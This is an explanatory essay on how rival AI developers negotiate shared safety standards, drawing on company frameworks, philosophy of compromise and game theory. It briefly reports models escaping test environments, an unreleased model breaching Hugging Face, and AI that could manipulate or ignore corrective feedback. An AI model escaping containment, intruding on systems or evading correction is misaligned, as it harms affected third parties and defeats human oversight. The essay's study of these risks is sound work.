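# How rival AI developers negotiate shared safety standards, and when this builds trust

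## Why rival AI developers negotiate over safety standards

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; Mistral, in France; and DeepSeek, in China. These companies compete for customers, researchers and computing power, but since 2023 they have also tried repeatedly to agree on common rules for keeping their models safe.

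Most safety rules in force still apply only to the company that wrote them. A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards, and much of it consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires the company to keep. A safety standard is a rule that several companies share. Companies must negotiate to move from frameworks to a standard because each wrote its framework around its own view of what is dangerous, and because safeguards cost money that a rival may choose not to spend.

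### The parts of a safety standard

A hypothetical rule could require a developer to test each new model on twenty simulated company networks before public release, with the model's refusals of dangerous requests switched off. If the model broke into five or more without human help, the developer could offer it only to customers whose identity and purpose it had checked, and would have to monitor how they used it. The developer would have to publish the score and the reasons for its decision within thirty days. An outside laboratory would repeat the test and publish its own result.

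The standard covers only help with cyber-attacks, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would pass. The test is the set of twenty networks, with the model's refusals turned off because an attacker may find a way round them. Similar tests already exist, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a prepared system and bring back a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. A single test can still miss what a skilled attacker would get out of the model later, and OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), treats any one result as a lower bound.

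The threshold is five networks out of twenty, the result that triggers the safeguard of vetted access and monitoring. The disclosure is publication of the score, and the checker is the outside laboratory. Small changes to these terms alter the rule a great deal. If "public release" becomes "any use, including by the developer's own staff", the rule also covers a model that the company runs in-house for months. If the developer may choose the laboratory and end its contract, the check is less reliable.

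### Values as well as interests

Each developer would like a rule that burdens its rivals more than itself. Bargaining over money or timing can often settle this conflict of interests. Developers also disagree about which harms matter most and who should have power over the technology, and those disagreements are harder to settle by compromise.

Rival developers rank risks differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects. OpenAI's framework covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because persuasion risks did not fit that definition,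 and because it believed many of them needed society-wide solutions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), by contrast, includes harmful manipulation as a risk domain, alongside weapons and cyber-attacks. So two companies that both test carefully may still disagree on what to test for.

Developers disagree more deeply about model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it works. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have published weights for anyone to download, and their leaders have defended the practice on principle. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a public letter in 2024 that open models would be safer because many people could scrutinise them. Mistral presented its first open model in 2023 as the start of an alternative to an AI oligopoly. Liang Wenfeng,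 the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that open release was more a matter of culture than of commerce. Anthropic treats weights mainly as something to guard, and wants developers to show that theft of their weights would not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Google takes a position in between, allowing that the benefits of releasing a dangerous model's weights may outweigh the risks. The invented rule above is not neutral in this dispute, because a developer cannot restrict a model to vetted customers once the public has downloaded it.

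OpenAI and Anthropic moved closer together in 2026 on the pace of AI development. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI accepted slower releases and said that it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra until they met its safety standards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved the training of its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. The two companies differ on broader limits. Amodei wants to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна reports in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* that OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers would revise as safety and cyber-defence improve. According to the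 same report, OpenAI does not want to hold back competition.

The developers divide less neatly over trust in government. Amodei has called for a law under which regulators could block commercial releases and even internal training. Yet the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the critic Nathan Calvin's charge that a draft bill from Anthropic would override much state law and make it very hard for the federal executive to stop a dangerous system. Thezvi also credits Anthropic with supporting export controls as OpenAI stopped supporting them. Amodei replied to Calvin, in part, that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each of the company's costly decisions. He is right, and the same applies to every statement in this area, though the values expressed may still be sincere. For example, a company that sells access to closed models has a commercial reason to think open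 weights are dangerous, while a company trying to catch up has a commercial reason to think they are healthy.

### One risk under three frameworks

The frameworks look alike, partly because the companies borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its own criteria for choosing risks. But the companies' promises about one specific danger, a model that can carry out cyber-attacks, are less alike.

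OpenAI has two thresholds for cyber-attacks. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Google has a "Critical Capability Level" for cyber-attacks, but not the lower "Tracked" level it has for some other dangers. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, none of them for cyber-attacks: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research.

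| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for cyber-attacks | None in this policy | High and Critical | Critical level, no Tracked level |
| When safeguards against misuse must be in place | No trigger specific to cyber-attacks | High: before external release. Critical: during development as well | Before external release, but not before internal use or further development |
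| Outside check | Obligatory if a model passes the automated-research threshold and the public report omits important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted, and if it is available and feasible | Outside parties "where required or appropriate" |
| If a rival is less careful | No promise to meet the industry-wide recommendations alone | May lower its safeguards, if it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival | May count weak safeguards on similar public models as a sign that its own release adds little risk |

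Even when OpenAI and Google use the same word, "Critical", they mean different things. For OpenAI, it is the upper of two levels and means an unprecedented kind of threat. For Google, it is the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, which is closer to what OpenAI calls High. Suppose a model has just met OpenAI's definition of High and its developer wants to use it widely in-house. OpenAI would need safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, while Google would not yet need its misuse safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy, the model's hacking skill would not by itself trigger any requirement. This doesn't mean Anthropic is careless about hacking, since it covers legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents. But a rival could not tell from the three policies which company had promised the most.

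Separate documents add to the difficulty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its second such document, has a category called "cyber offense" for large-scale, sophisticated attacks. One criterion is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors, which is a different question from whether it can break into hardened systems unaided.

Developers also rely heavily on judgement when deciding how to act on a test result. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August 2026 that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at Critical until the company had specified adequate safeguards.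 By November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported, the company was releasing a Critical-rated model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. The release may well be consistent with the framework, which allows progress once the safeguards exist, but an outsider who took "Critical" to mean "stop" would have misread the promise. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, similarly criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

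### Why a company might want a shared rule

The most obvious reason is that developers fear being undercut by rivals with weaker safeguards. Safeguards take computing power and time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Anthropic's six-week delay is substantial in a market where, Amodei estimates, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A developer that accepts such burdens alone may lose ground to one that does not, and the public may be no safer. Google says some of its own safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations offered similar protection. Anthropic, which until February 2026 had promised to pause even if its rivals did not, now argues that a lone pause could let the developers with the weakest protections set the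 pace. OpenAI's recent call for common standards likewise aims to keep cautious companies from ending up in a worse commercial position.

Rival developers also negotiate because the damage from an accident spreads beyond the company that caused it. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as one of two developments that made stronger safeguards more urgent. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the other frontier laboratories also came under greater scrutiny, after incidents in which models escaped their test environments.

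The prospect of regulation gives developers another reason to negotiate. Legislators need a text to start from, and company frameworks have supplied one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists these frameworks among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A company that helps write the common rule early therefore has some influence over any binding rule that follows, while a company that stays away may have to comply with a competitor's wording.

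### Why it might refuse

A company wants safety rules to bind its rivals because the rules are burdensome, and it is reluctant to be bound itself for the same reason. A shared rule prevents it from skipping a test or shortening a review when a launch is near. The rule can also restrict the capability the company hopes to sell. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity. Customers want the model for the same hacking ability that makes it dangerous, so a standard that restricted models at a low level of that ability would hurt OpenAI more than a developer with no such product.

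Secrecy limits what developers disclose and what rivals can check. Anthropic promises a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, but may remove trade secrets and details of its training methods. Its outside reviewers see almost everything, but may not publish confidential facts such as a model's architecture, cost or size. OpenAI also allows itself to redact results to protect intellectual property. These are ordinary business precautions, but they leave rivals with less information than they would like. Competition law is another worry because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products can resemble a cartel.

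The leading developer has reason to hesitate over a delay that applies to everyone, because it gives rivals time to catch up. A company that is behind may suspect that the leader is proposing safeguards only a rich company can afford. Both concerns can be partly right about the same rule.

### What trust means between rivals

Trust between rivals is the expectation that another party will keep to agreed terms even when it would gain by breaking them. If a developer would have run a required hacking test anyway for its own purposes, its compliance is little evidence that rivals can trust it.

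Suppose that, under the invented rule, a developer's model breaks into six of the twenty networks a week before launch, and a competitor has just released a strong model. By rerunning the test with a tighter time limit, the developer could probably lower the score to four and sell to everyone. Its rivals trust it, in the sense used here, if they expect it to restrict the model anyway. They don't have to like the developer or share its views on open weights. If an outside laboratory repeated the test, they wouldn't need to trust the developer as much, but they would have to trust the laboratory.

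Anthropic's policy accounts for this problem. If the company has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match their safety and to delay its own models until it can. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether such conditions hold. As long as each company defines its thresholds in its own words and judges for itself when a model has crossed them, a rival that sees a worrying release often cannot tell whether the company broke its promise or meant something different by it.

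## What a compromise is when the parties do not share values

Developers who signed a common text could agree on what "Critical" means, but they would still rank the dangers of AI differently. Political philosophers have studied such agreements for decades, usually in cases of religious toleration, abortion law or peace treaties. They distinguish several kinds, and two agreements with identical wording can have very different outcomes once one party could gain by breaking them.

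### Between consensus and capitulation

Suppose one developer wants an outside laboratory to test every new model for eight weeks before release, and another wants no outside testing. If the second developer studies the evidence and concludes that eight weeks is right, the two have reached a consensus, because both accept the same terms as right. If they settle on four weeks while each still prefers its own proposal, they have made a compromise. If the second developer accepts eight weeks under threat and gets nothing in return, it has capitulated.

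The philosopher Martin Golding, in his 1979 essay *The Nature of Compromise*, tied compromise to how the parties regard each other. The legal scholar Carrie Menkel-Meadow, in *Ethics of Compromise*, quotes his view that compromise involves "a degree of moral acknowledgement of the other party". Martin Benjamin, who wrote the first book-length treatment of the subject, was more concerned with how yielding affects the person who yields. He asked whether people can compromise without being compromised, according to the bookseller Loot's synopsis.

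Compromise differs from consensus in why a party changes its position. In *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, the philosopher Simon Căbulea May (2005) argues that a person who corrects a moral position has come to see it as mistaken, while a person who compromises still thinks the old position was better and gives it up only because others disagree. Politicians often prefer to blur this distinction. *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* reproduces an exchange from a *60 Minutes* interview with John Boehner shortly before he became Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Boehner was happy to speak of working together, but when the interviewer said that this also meant compromising, he answered that he would not compromise on his principles.

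The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson (2010), in an article that preceded their book *The Spirit of Compromise*, distinguish compromise from capitulation. In a compromise, every side sacrifices something but sees the result as an improvement on the status quo. Each side also still believes that the terms would have been better if its opponents had been more reasonable. Their main example is the American tax reform of 1986, in which Democrats accepted a cut in the top rate from 50% to 28% in order to close loopholes for the wealthy, and Republicans accepted the loss of $30 billion a year in deductions in order to lower rates. Both parties gave up something they had defended on principle, and both thought the new law was better than the old one.

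A deal that splits the difference is a compromise only if each side gives up something of its own. Winston Churchill compared the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, to a robbery. The robber demands one pound at pistol point, then two, and finally settles for one pound, seventeen shillings and sixpence. He gives up nothing of his own by lowering his demand.

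### What the parties appreciate in each other

The philosopher Avishai Margalit's *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (2006), the lectures behind his book *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, distinguishes a thin, "anemic" sense of compromise from a fuller, "sanguine" one. In the anemic sense, any deal that benefits both sides is a compromise. Margalit's example comes from the Book of Genesis, where Abraham buys a burial place for his wife from Ephron. If the plot is worth 450 silver shekels to Abraham and 200 to Ephron, any price in between leaves both better off. They settled on 400, which on those valuations gave Ephron 200 of the 250 shekels of joint gain and Abraham 50. Bargaining theory can describe this deal without mentioning what either man thought of the other.

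A sanguine compromise has further conditions, though a deal need not fully meet every one. Both sides make concessions and end up somewhere near the middle, which for Abraham and Ephron would have been 325 shekels. Each gives up the hope of having everything, which Margalit's *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* calls the "dream point", according to Krista Thomason's review. The agreement breaks a deadlock, and neither side coerces the other. The concessions also show that each side recognizes the other's point of view. A strong party may even take less than it could get, to avoid appearing to dominate. Margalit finds this idea in the Talmud, where a person who could win in court may give way "for the sake of peace", and so acknowledge that the rival's claim has force.

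Recognition can also change what the parties are arguing about. Margalit suggests that if Jews and Muslims agreed to treat their dispute over the Temple Mount in Jerusalem as a question of who uses the place rather than who is sovereign there, they would already have taken the main step. Similarly, AI developers are unlikely to agree on whether releasing open weights is right, but they might negotiate which tests a model must pass before anyone publishes its weights.

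Gutmann and Thompson put more weight on the opponent's good faith than on the opponent's argument. They define mutual respect as dealing constructively with opponents and assuming that they act partly out of self-interest and partly to do what they think is right. This goes beyond toleration, which only requires people to leave one another alone. Negotiators need to assume mixed motives because they can never be sure they got the best terms available. If they believe the other side is bargaining honestly, they can settle without feeling that they have betrayed their supporters.

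The parties' motives do not have to be noble. Senator Bob Packwood, a long-standing opponent of tax reform, switched sides in 1986, and Gutmann and Thompson think he must have weighed his chances of re-election. His colleagues worked with him anyway. The same applies to AI companies, because no negotiation would start if a developer first had to prove to its rivals that its motives were pure.

The parties to a compromise can appreciate several things about one another. Golding's acknowledgement concerns standing, meaning that the other party's agreement counts. Margalit's recognition concerns the other party's reasons, and Gutmann and Thompson's respect concerns its good faith and willingness to sacrifice something in return. A developer that publishes its weights could grant all of this to a rival that keeps its weights private. It could accept that the rival has a right to help write the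 rules, that theft of weights is a serious worry, and that the rival gave up something significant when it delayed a launch. It would not have to concede that publishing weights is wrong or that its own policy was a mistake, or agree to stop arguing for that policy next year.

### Truces, shared terms and unexplained rules

Compromise lies between two kinds of agreement that the philosopher John Rawls contrasted in *Political Liberalism* (1993). One, a modus vivendi, is a truce that each party keeps because, given the balance of power, it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Rawls's example is toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both groups believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion, so either would have abandoned toleration if it had become dominant.

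An overlapping consensus can contain the same terms, but each party supports them for its own moral reasons. A religious believer might defend toleration because forced faith is worthless, and a secular liberal because people have a right to run their own lives. Neither would abandon toleration after gaining power, which was Rawls's test for an overlapping consensus. An overlapping consensus is not a compromise in May's sense, because no party settles for terms it considers morally second-best.

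The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a less demanding arrangement in a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. People often agree on a particular rule without agreeing on why it is right, and avoid conflict by leaving the reasons out. One person may want to protect an endangered species out of duty to nature, and another because the species may yield a medicine. Both can support the same law as long as nobody insists that it state a reason. Such agreements usually concern narrower matters than the basic principles of justice covered by Rawls's overlapping consensus, and the parties can support them for any reason, whereas Rawls requires moral ones.

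The difference matters in practice when one developer pulls ahead. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have equally capable models and agree that an outside laboratory will test each new model for four weeks before release and publish the result. A year later, Birch has a model that Alder cannot match for at least nine months. Birch could release it sooner and keep its secrets from the testers by skipping the test, and it now gains little from Alder's restraint. Birch's next step depends on the kind of agreement it made.

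| Kind of agreement | Why Birch signed | What to expect once Birch leads |
|---|---|---|
| Modus vivendi | Alder was equally strong and would have skipped testing if Birch did | Birch drops the tests as soon as leaving costs less than staying |
| Compromise | Birch preferred other terms, but yielded because Alder yielded too | Birch keeps its word for the agreed period, then may ask for easier terms |
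| Overlapping consensus | Birch's own moral outlook supports independent testing | Birch carries on, since the lead does not affect its reasons |
| Incompletely theorised agreement | Birch accepted the rule and nobody discussed the grounds | Birch tests ordinary releases, but the companies quarrel over cases the rule did not foresee |

As an example of the last row, suppose Alder supported testing because a model might misbehave inside the company that built it, while Birch supported it only to protect the public from malicious customers. If Birch then uses its new model in-house for six months without releasing it, Alder will say that the tests are overdue, and Birch will say that the rule does not apply yet. Both can be sincere, because they never agreed on the rule's purpose.

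The prediction for compromise is less certain than the others. May accepts that parties ought to keep a bargain even if they made it for purely practical reasons. A promise can therefore keep Birch committed to the tests for a while after the balance of power shifts, which a truce would not do. But the promise gives Birch no reason to offer the same terms when the agreement expires, or to close a loophole that now favours it. A compromise between developers is thus more likely to weaken at renewal than to collapse as soon as one of them takes the lead.

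While the two companies are level, an outsider cannot tell these cases apart, because in all of them both companies send their models to the laboratory. A year of compliance is therefore weak evidence of trust. Whether the companies keep complying after one takes the lead is better evidence, though still imperfect. Birch might carry on testing only because its customers demand it, or leave because the laboratory leaked its secrets. If Alder treats the rule as a matter of principle while Birch treats it as a truce, the rule will last only as long as Birch has an interest in keeping it. Attitudes can change, however. Rawls thought that people who accepted toleration reluctantly might come to value it after living under it for long enough.

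### May's objection: disagreement gives only practical reasons

May argues that moral disagreement is never in itself a reason to compromise. He imagines a politician, Jane, who after long reflection supports what is in fact the best policy on abortion. If her party lacks a majority, she has a pragmatic reason to accept less, because otherwise she might achieve nothing. Some philosophers think that even if her party wins decisively, she should still soften the policy out of regard for the minority, but May sees no good argument for this.

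May considers four arguments that Jane should compromise with her opponents. The first is that she might be wrong, but May replies that a policy halfway between two doubtful positions is just as doubtful. The second is that respect requires her to yield. May thinks she can show respect by answering her opponents' arguments carefully, avoiding insults and working with them on other matters. The third is that a democratic government should accommodate everyone, to which he replies that she can include her opponents in the debate without enacting part of their programme. The fourth is Gutmann and Thompson's argument from reciprocity, that rules binding on all should be acceptable to all. May answers that fair terms have to benefit everyone by a reasonable standard, and that a policy can do so even if some reasonable people reject it on moral grounds.

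Several philosophers have replied to May. *On the possibility of principled moral compromise* (2013) argues that compromise shows respect for people whom we have reason to regard as our equals in judgement, and that it acknowledges our own limits as moral reasoners. May had partly anticipated this by arguing that the mere possibility of error gives Jane no reason to change her policy unless someone also shows her where the error lies. The reply is stronger where the disagreement is partly about facts. If a competent rival judges that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the model's developer has some evidence that it could. But in May's terms, a developer that changes its policy on that evidence is correcting its view, not compromising. May's objection is strongest on questions that no experiment can settle, such as how much public risk is worth accepting for the sake of open access.

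*What does morality require when we disagree?* starts from the fact that most people think they have a moral reason to accept democratic decisions they disagree with. They can be right only if disagreement sometimes changes what it is right to do, all things considered. If it does so for voting, it may do so for compromise as well. This is a good reply to May in his own setting, a legislature, but it applies poorly to AI developers, who have no common electorate and no vote that binds them all.

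If May is right, safety agreements between rivals rest on pragmatic reasons, which he says are sometimes the weightiest moral reasons a politician has. A developer that fears catastrophe has such a reason to accept a weak shared rule over none, but only while its rivals can refuse a stronger one. A developer in Jane's position after the election, with a long lead and confidence in its own judgement, would no longer have a reason to compromise. Its rivals would have to rely on its word, on outside checks, or on any penalty the agreement set for leaving.

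### Integrity and the limits of trade

Menkel-Meadow quotes a sharper version of Benjamin's worry about being compromised, the philosopher David Luban's warning that people who negotiate "treat your principles as mere interests". A company that has called open release a matter of principle, and then gives it up in exchange for a softer testing rule, seems to admit that the principle was always negotiable.

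Margalit explains why compromise feels like betrayal in some disputes and like ordinary business in others. In what he calls the economic picture of politics, goods can replace one another, so people can always strike a deal. In the religious picture, some things are holy, and bargaining over them already means giving them up. He adds that negotiators can use the language of the holy as a tactic. Declaring a demand sacred makes it harder for them to back down, which puts pressure on the other side. But a negotiator who meant only to drive a hard bargain may then find it impossible to back down. A chief executive who tells employees and customers that open weights are essential to freedom makes it similarly hard for the company to change its position, whether or not the belief is sincere.

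Gutmann and Thompson reject the common advice to compromise on interests but never on principles. Few important interests can be separated from principles. A dispute about the cost of health care, for example, is also a dispute about what people owe one another. And a politician who votes down a bill that would insure millions more people because it falls short of universal coverage serves that principle poorly. They want politicians to use principles to judge the direction of a change, without rejecting every agreement that falls short. They also observe that a record of standing firm can make compromise easier. Senator Edward Kennedy's record gave his allies reason to believe him when he told them a bill was the best they could get.

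This answers the charge that conceding any point of principle means losing integrity. It does not justify every concession, because a developer must still show that the shared rule serves its principle better than having no rule. Gutmann and Thompson accept that some compromises improve on the status quo and then block further progress. A weak testing standard could do this if legislators took it as proof that the industry needed no law.

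Margalit's outer limit is the rotten compromise, which establishes or maintains a political order of systematic cruelty and humiliation, where humiliation means treating human beings as if they were not human. His test case is the agreement behind the American constitution, which allowed the import of slaves until 1808 and required states to hand back people who had escaped. He asks whether the framers could honestly have believed that forming the union would help to end slavery, and whether it would do so within a generation. He rejects bargains that sacrifice the living for a promised future, and thinks the clause's twenty years were at the limit of what this test allows. In the lectures he allows one exception, for a rotten compromise that prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. Philosophy Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise* presents the later book as stricter, with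 one humiliating clause spoiling the whole agreement and no circumstances excusing it.

Gutmann and Thompson think any such line is inadequate. Wherever it falls, it will rule out some agreements that would have reduced suffering. It also requires people to judge in advance what a negotiation could achieve, which they rarely know. And an agreement that the line permits may still be bad. This last criticism is the most relevant to AI. A standard that exempted every model its drafters used in-house would not be comparable to slavery, so Margalit's limit could not rule it out, but it might still be a poor standard.

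### People who are not at the table

Margalit also notes that the people who suffer under a rotten compromise usually had no part in making it. Enslaved people did not negotiate the American constitution. He argues that Britain and France did make a compromise at Munich, at the expense of Czechoslovakia, which was not in the talks.

Agreements between AI developers are open to the same objection in a milder form. Three large companies could agree on a safety test so expensive that no small developer could afford it. They could restrict open weights that university researchers depend on, or accept a level of risk that falls mainly on the public. Each company might be better off than before, and the deal would then pass Gutmann and Thompson's minimal test if "all sides" meant only the negotiating companies.

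Legislators compromise on behalf of voters, who can remove them, and on many theories of democracy they owe the public reasons that free and equal citizens could accept. Companies answer to their owners and boards, and people harmed by a model have no such vote. Outsiders would be better protected if governments took part. Margalit accepts that two parties can reach a real compromise even when a third party has forced them to negotiate, provided they decide for themselves what to concede. A government could require developers to agree on a testing standard, let them settle its terms, and refuse to approve any version that shifted burdens onto outsiders. Publishing drafts and giving smaller developers seats in the negotiations would also offer some protection, but less.

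### The patchwork quilt

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply the case for living with disagreement to AI. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They challenge what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would come to share the same values. They believe that much work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the right goals, takes this for granted. They compare the assumption to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry, and say that researchers can drop the axiom of convergence and still have a workable approach to AI safety.

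Leibo and colleagues take their alternative image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who likened moral progress to sewing together a large, colourful quilt. The patches are communities with lasting differences, and the stitches are conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of negotiation. People can obey a rule without sharing the values behind it. They may accept a judge's unwelcome ruling because they think the procedure is legitimate, comply because the state would otherwise force them, support a system that happens to benefit them, or follow established practice. In Rawls's terms, several of these motives would produce only a modus vivendi, but Leibo and colleagues think a society can function on them.

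For AI systems, they recommend four things: more information about the setting a system works in, norms that each community can adjust, continual learning from feedback, and authority spread over many overlapping bodies. They write mainly about how AI should behave among different communities, not about bargaining between the companies that build it, but two obstacles to collective action on safety that they discuss also apply to developers. The start-up problem is that "prevent human extinction" sounds like a shared goal, but the differences in values return when someone has to say which sacrifices are acceptable and who must make them. The free-rider problem comes later, when each participant is tempted to benefit from others' safety efforts without contributing.

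One objection is that the argument underrates agreement on facts. Leibo and colleagues largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion, and treat standards of evidence as norms that vary between cultures. Yet they cite empirical research to support their own view, and they accept that better information can resolve some disagreements. A safety standard depends on resolving disagreements of that kind. Developers with opposite views on open weights can still watch the same model break into six of twenty networks, but the test is of little use to them if they cannot agree on the count.

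Leibo and colleagues deny that their view is relativist, arguing that ways of managing conflict can be studied and judged even where communities' norms differ. They also concede that pluralist societies often rely on widely held rules of procedure and on the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. This is reasonable, but it brings back a limited form of convergence. Rival developers would also have to agree on some things, for instance that a company may not falsify its test results.

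Local variation in rules is also harder to defend when the harm spreads. A community that lets its chatbot tell coarser jokes does little harm to other communities, but a developer that adopts a weaker rule for models that can hack may expose outsiders to damage, as in the Hugging Face breach, even if those outsiders chose a stricter rule. Developers need a common minimum for these risks, even if their rules differ above it.

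The most serious difficulty is that Leibo and colleagues do not say what would restrain a developer that had already moved far ahead of the rest, although a patchwork of rival institutions may well restrain developers that are roughly equal. They argue that the main danger from advanced AI is that a single actor or close coalition gains enough power to destabilise the whole system, and they look to many centres of authority to prevent it. For AI systems strong enough to manipulate or ignore the feedback meant to correct them, they call for decentralised feedback that grows stronger under attack, but they do not explain how to build it.

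## How concessions and reciprocity build trust

Alder and Birch, the two invented companies that agreed to four weeks of outside testing, must each decide whether to comply or skip the test. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much one company has to trust the other before complying makes sense. Suppose the outcomes have these values, with Alder's listed first in each pair.

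| | Birch complies | Birch ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder complies** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Alder ignores the rule** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best when both comply. A company that complies alone gets 0, because it waits four weeks while its rival takes the customers. The rival gets 3, because it gains sales but loses the benefit of selling in an industry the public considers safe.

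### How much trust a rule needs

Let p be Alder's estimate of the probability that Birch will comply. If Alder complies, its expected payoff is 4p, because it gets 4 when Birch complies and nothing otherwise. If Alder ignores the rule, its expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Complying is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p is above 2/3. If Alder puts the chance at 60%, it will skip the test, even though it would prefer that both companies tested. If Birch reasons the same way, both end up with 2, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that it was right to be suspicious.

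An outside check reduces how much the companies need to trust each other before complying. Suppose the laboratory announces when a company has skipped its test, and the loss of customers cuts the payoff for being the only company to ignore the rule from 3 to 1. Alder's expected payoff from ignoring the rule is now p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p, so complying has the higher expected payoff once p is above 0.4. Alder also has reason to raise its estimate of p, because Birch faces the same check.

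Now suppose there is no check, and a company that ignores the rule alone gets 5, more than the 4 it gets when both comply. Alder can expect 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, from ignoring the rule. Complying would be better only if p were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each company does better by ignoring the rule however much it trusts the other, although both would prefer 4 each to 2 each.

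Repetition can solve this problem. Suppose the companies release models indefinitely, and one breach ends cooperation for good. Let w be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the present one, so that a payoff of 2 next round is worth 2w today. A company that breaks the rule gets 5 instead of 4 now, but 2 instead of 4 in every later round. The later losses are worth 2w/(1 − w) today. Complying is at least as good as breaking the rule if these losses are at least as large as the immediate gain of 1, which is true when w is at least 1/3.

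This condition can be harder to meet than it looks, because w includes the chance of another round as well as the company's patience. A developer that expects its next model to settle the race puts little weight on what follows. Slow detection also makes cooperation harder. If Birch could break the rule for two rounds before Alder noticed, w would have to be at least 0.58. If both companies knew which round was the last, each would break the rule in that round, so neither would have a reason to comply in the round before it.

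### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied repeated dilemmas of this kind by inviting game theorists to submit computer programs to play them. In his first tournament, around 1980, fourteen entries and a program that moved at random played matches of 200 rounds. In each round, players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator 0. The winner was Tit for Tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 62 entries and no fixed last round. Tit for Tat won again, although the entrants knew it had won the first.

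Axelrod found that successful programs were rarely the first to defect, answered a defection promptly, returned to cooperation once the opponent did, and behaved simply enough for an opponent to understand them. Tit for Tat never outscored its opponent in an individual match, but it won the tournament because it kept reaching mutual cooperation while more aggressive programs lowered one another's scores. Similarly, an agreement that leaves a developer slightly worse off than its rival may still be a good one for that developer.

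Tit for Tat's result depends on which other programs enter, because no strategy is best against every set of opponents. Tit for Tat also handles mistakes badly. Suppose Alder's test report arrives late for an innocent reason, and Birch takes this as a breach and skips its own next test. Alder retaliates in the following round, and the companies can go on punishing each other in turn. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, recommend a degree of forgiveness for this reason. But a company that forgives too readily gives its rival a reason to present every breach as an accident, so forgiveness works better when an outside checker can tell accidents from deliberate breaches.

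Another limitation of Tit for Tat is that two companies following it will keep ignoring a rule once both have ignored it, because each copies the other's last move. To end this, one of them has to make a concession that the other has not yet earned.

### Osgood's graduated initiatives

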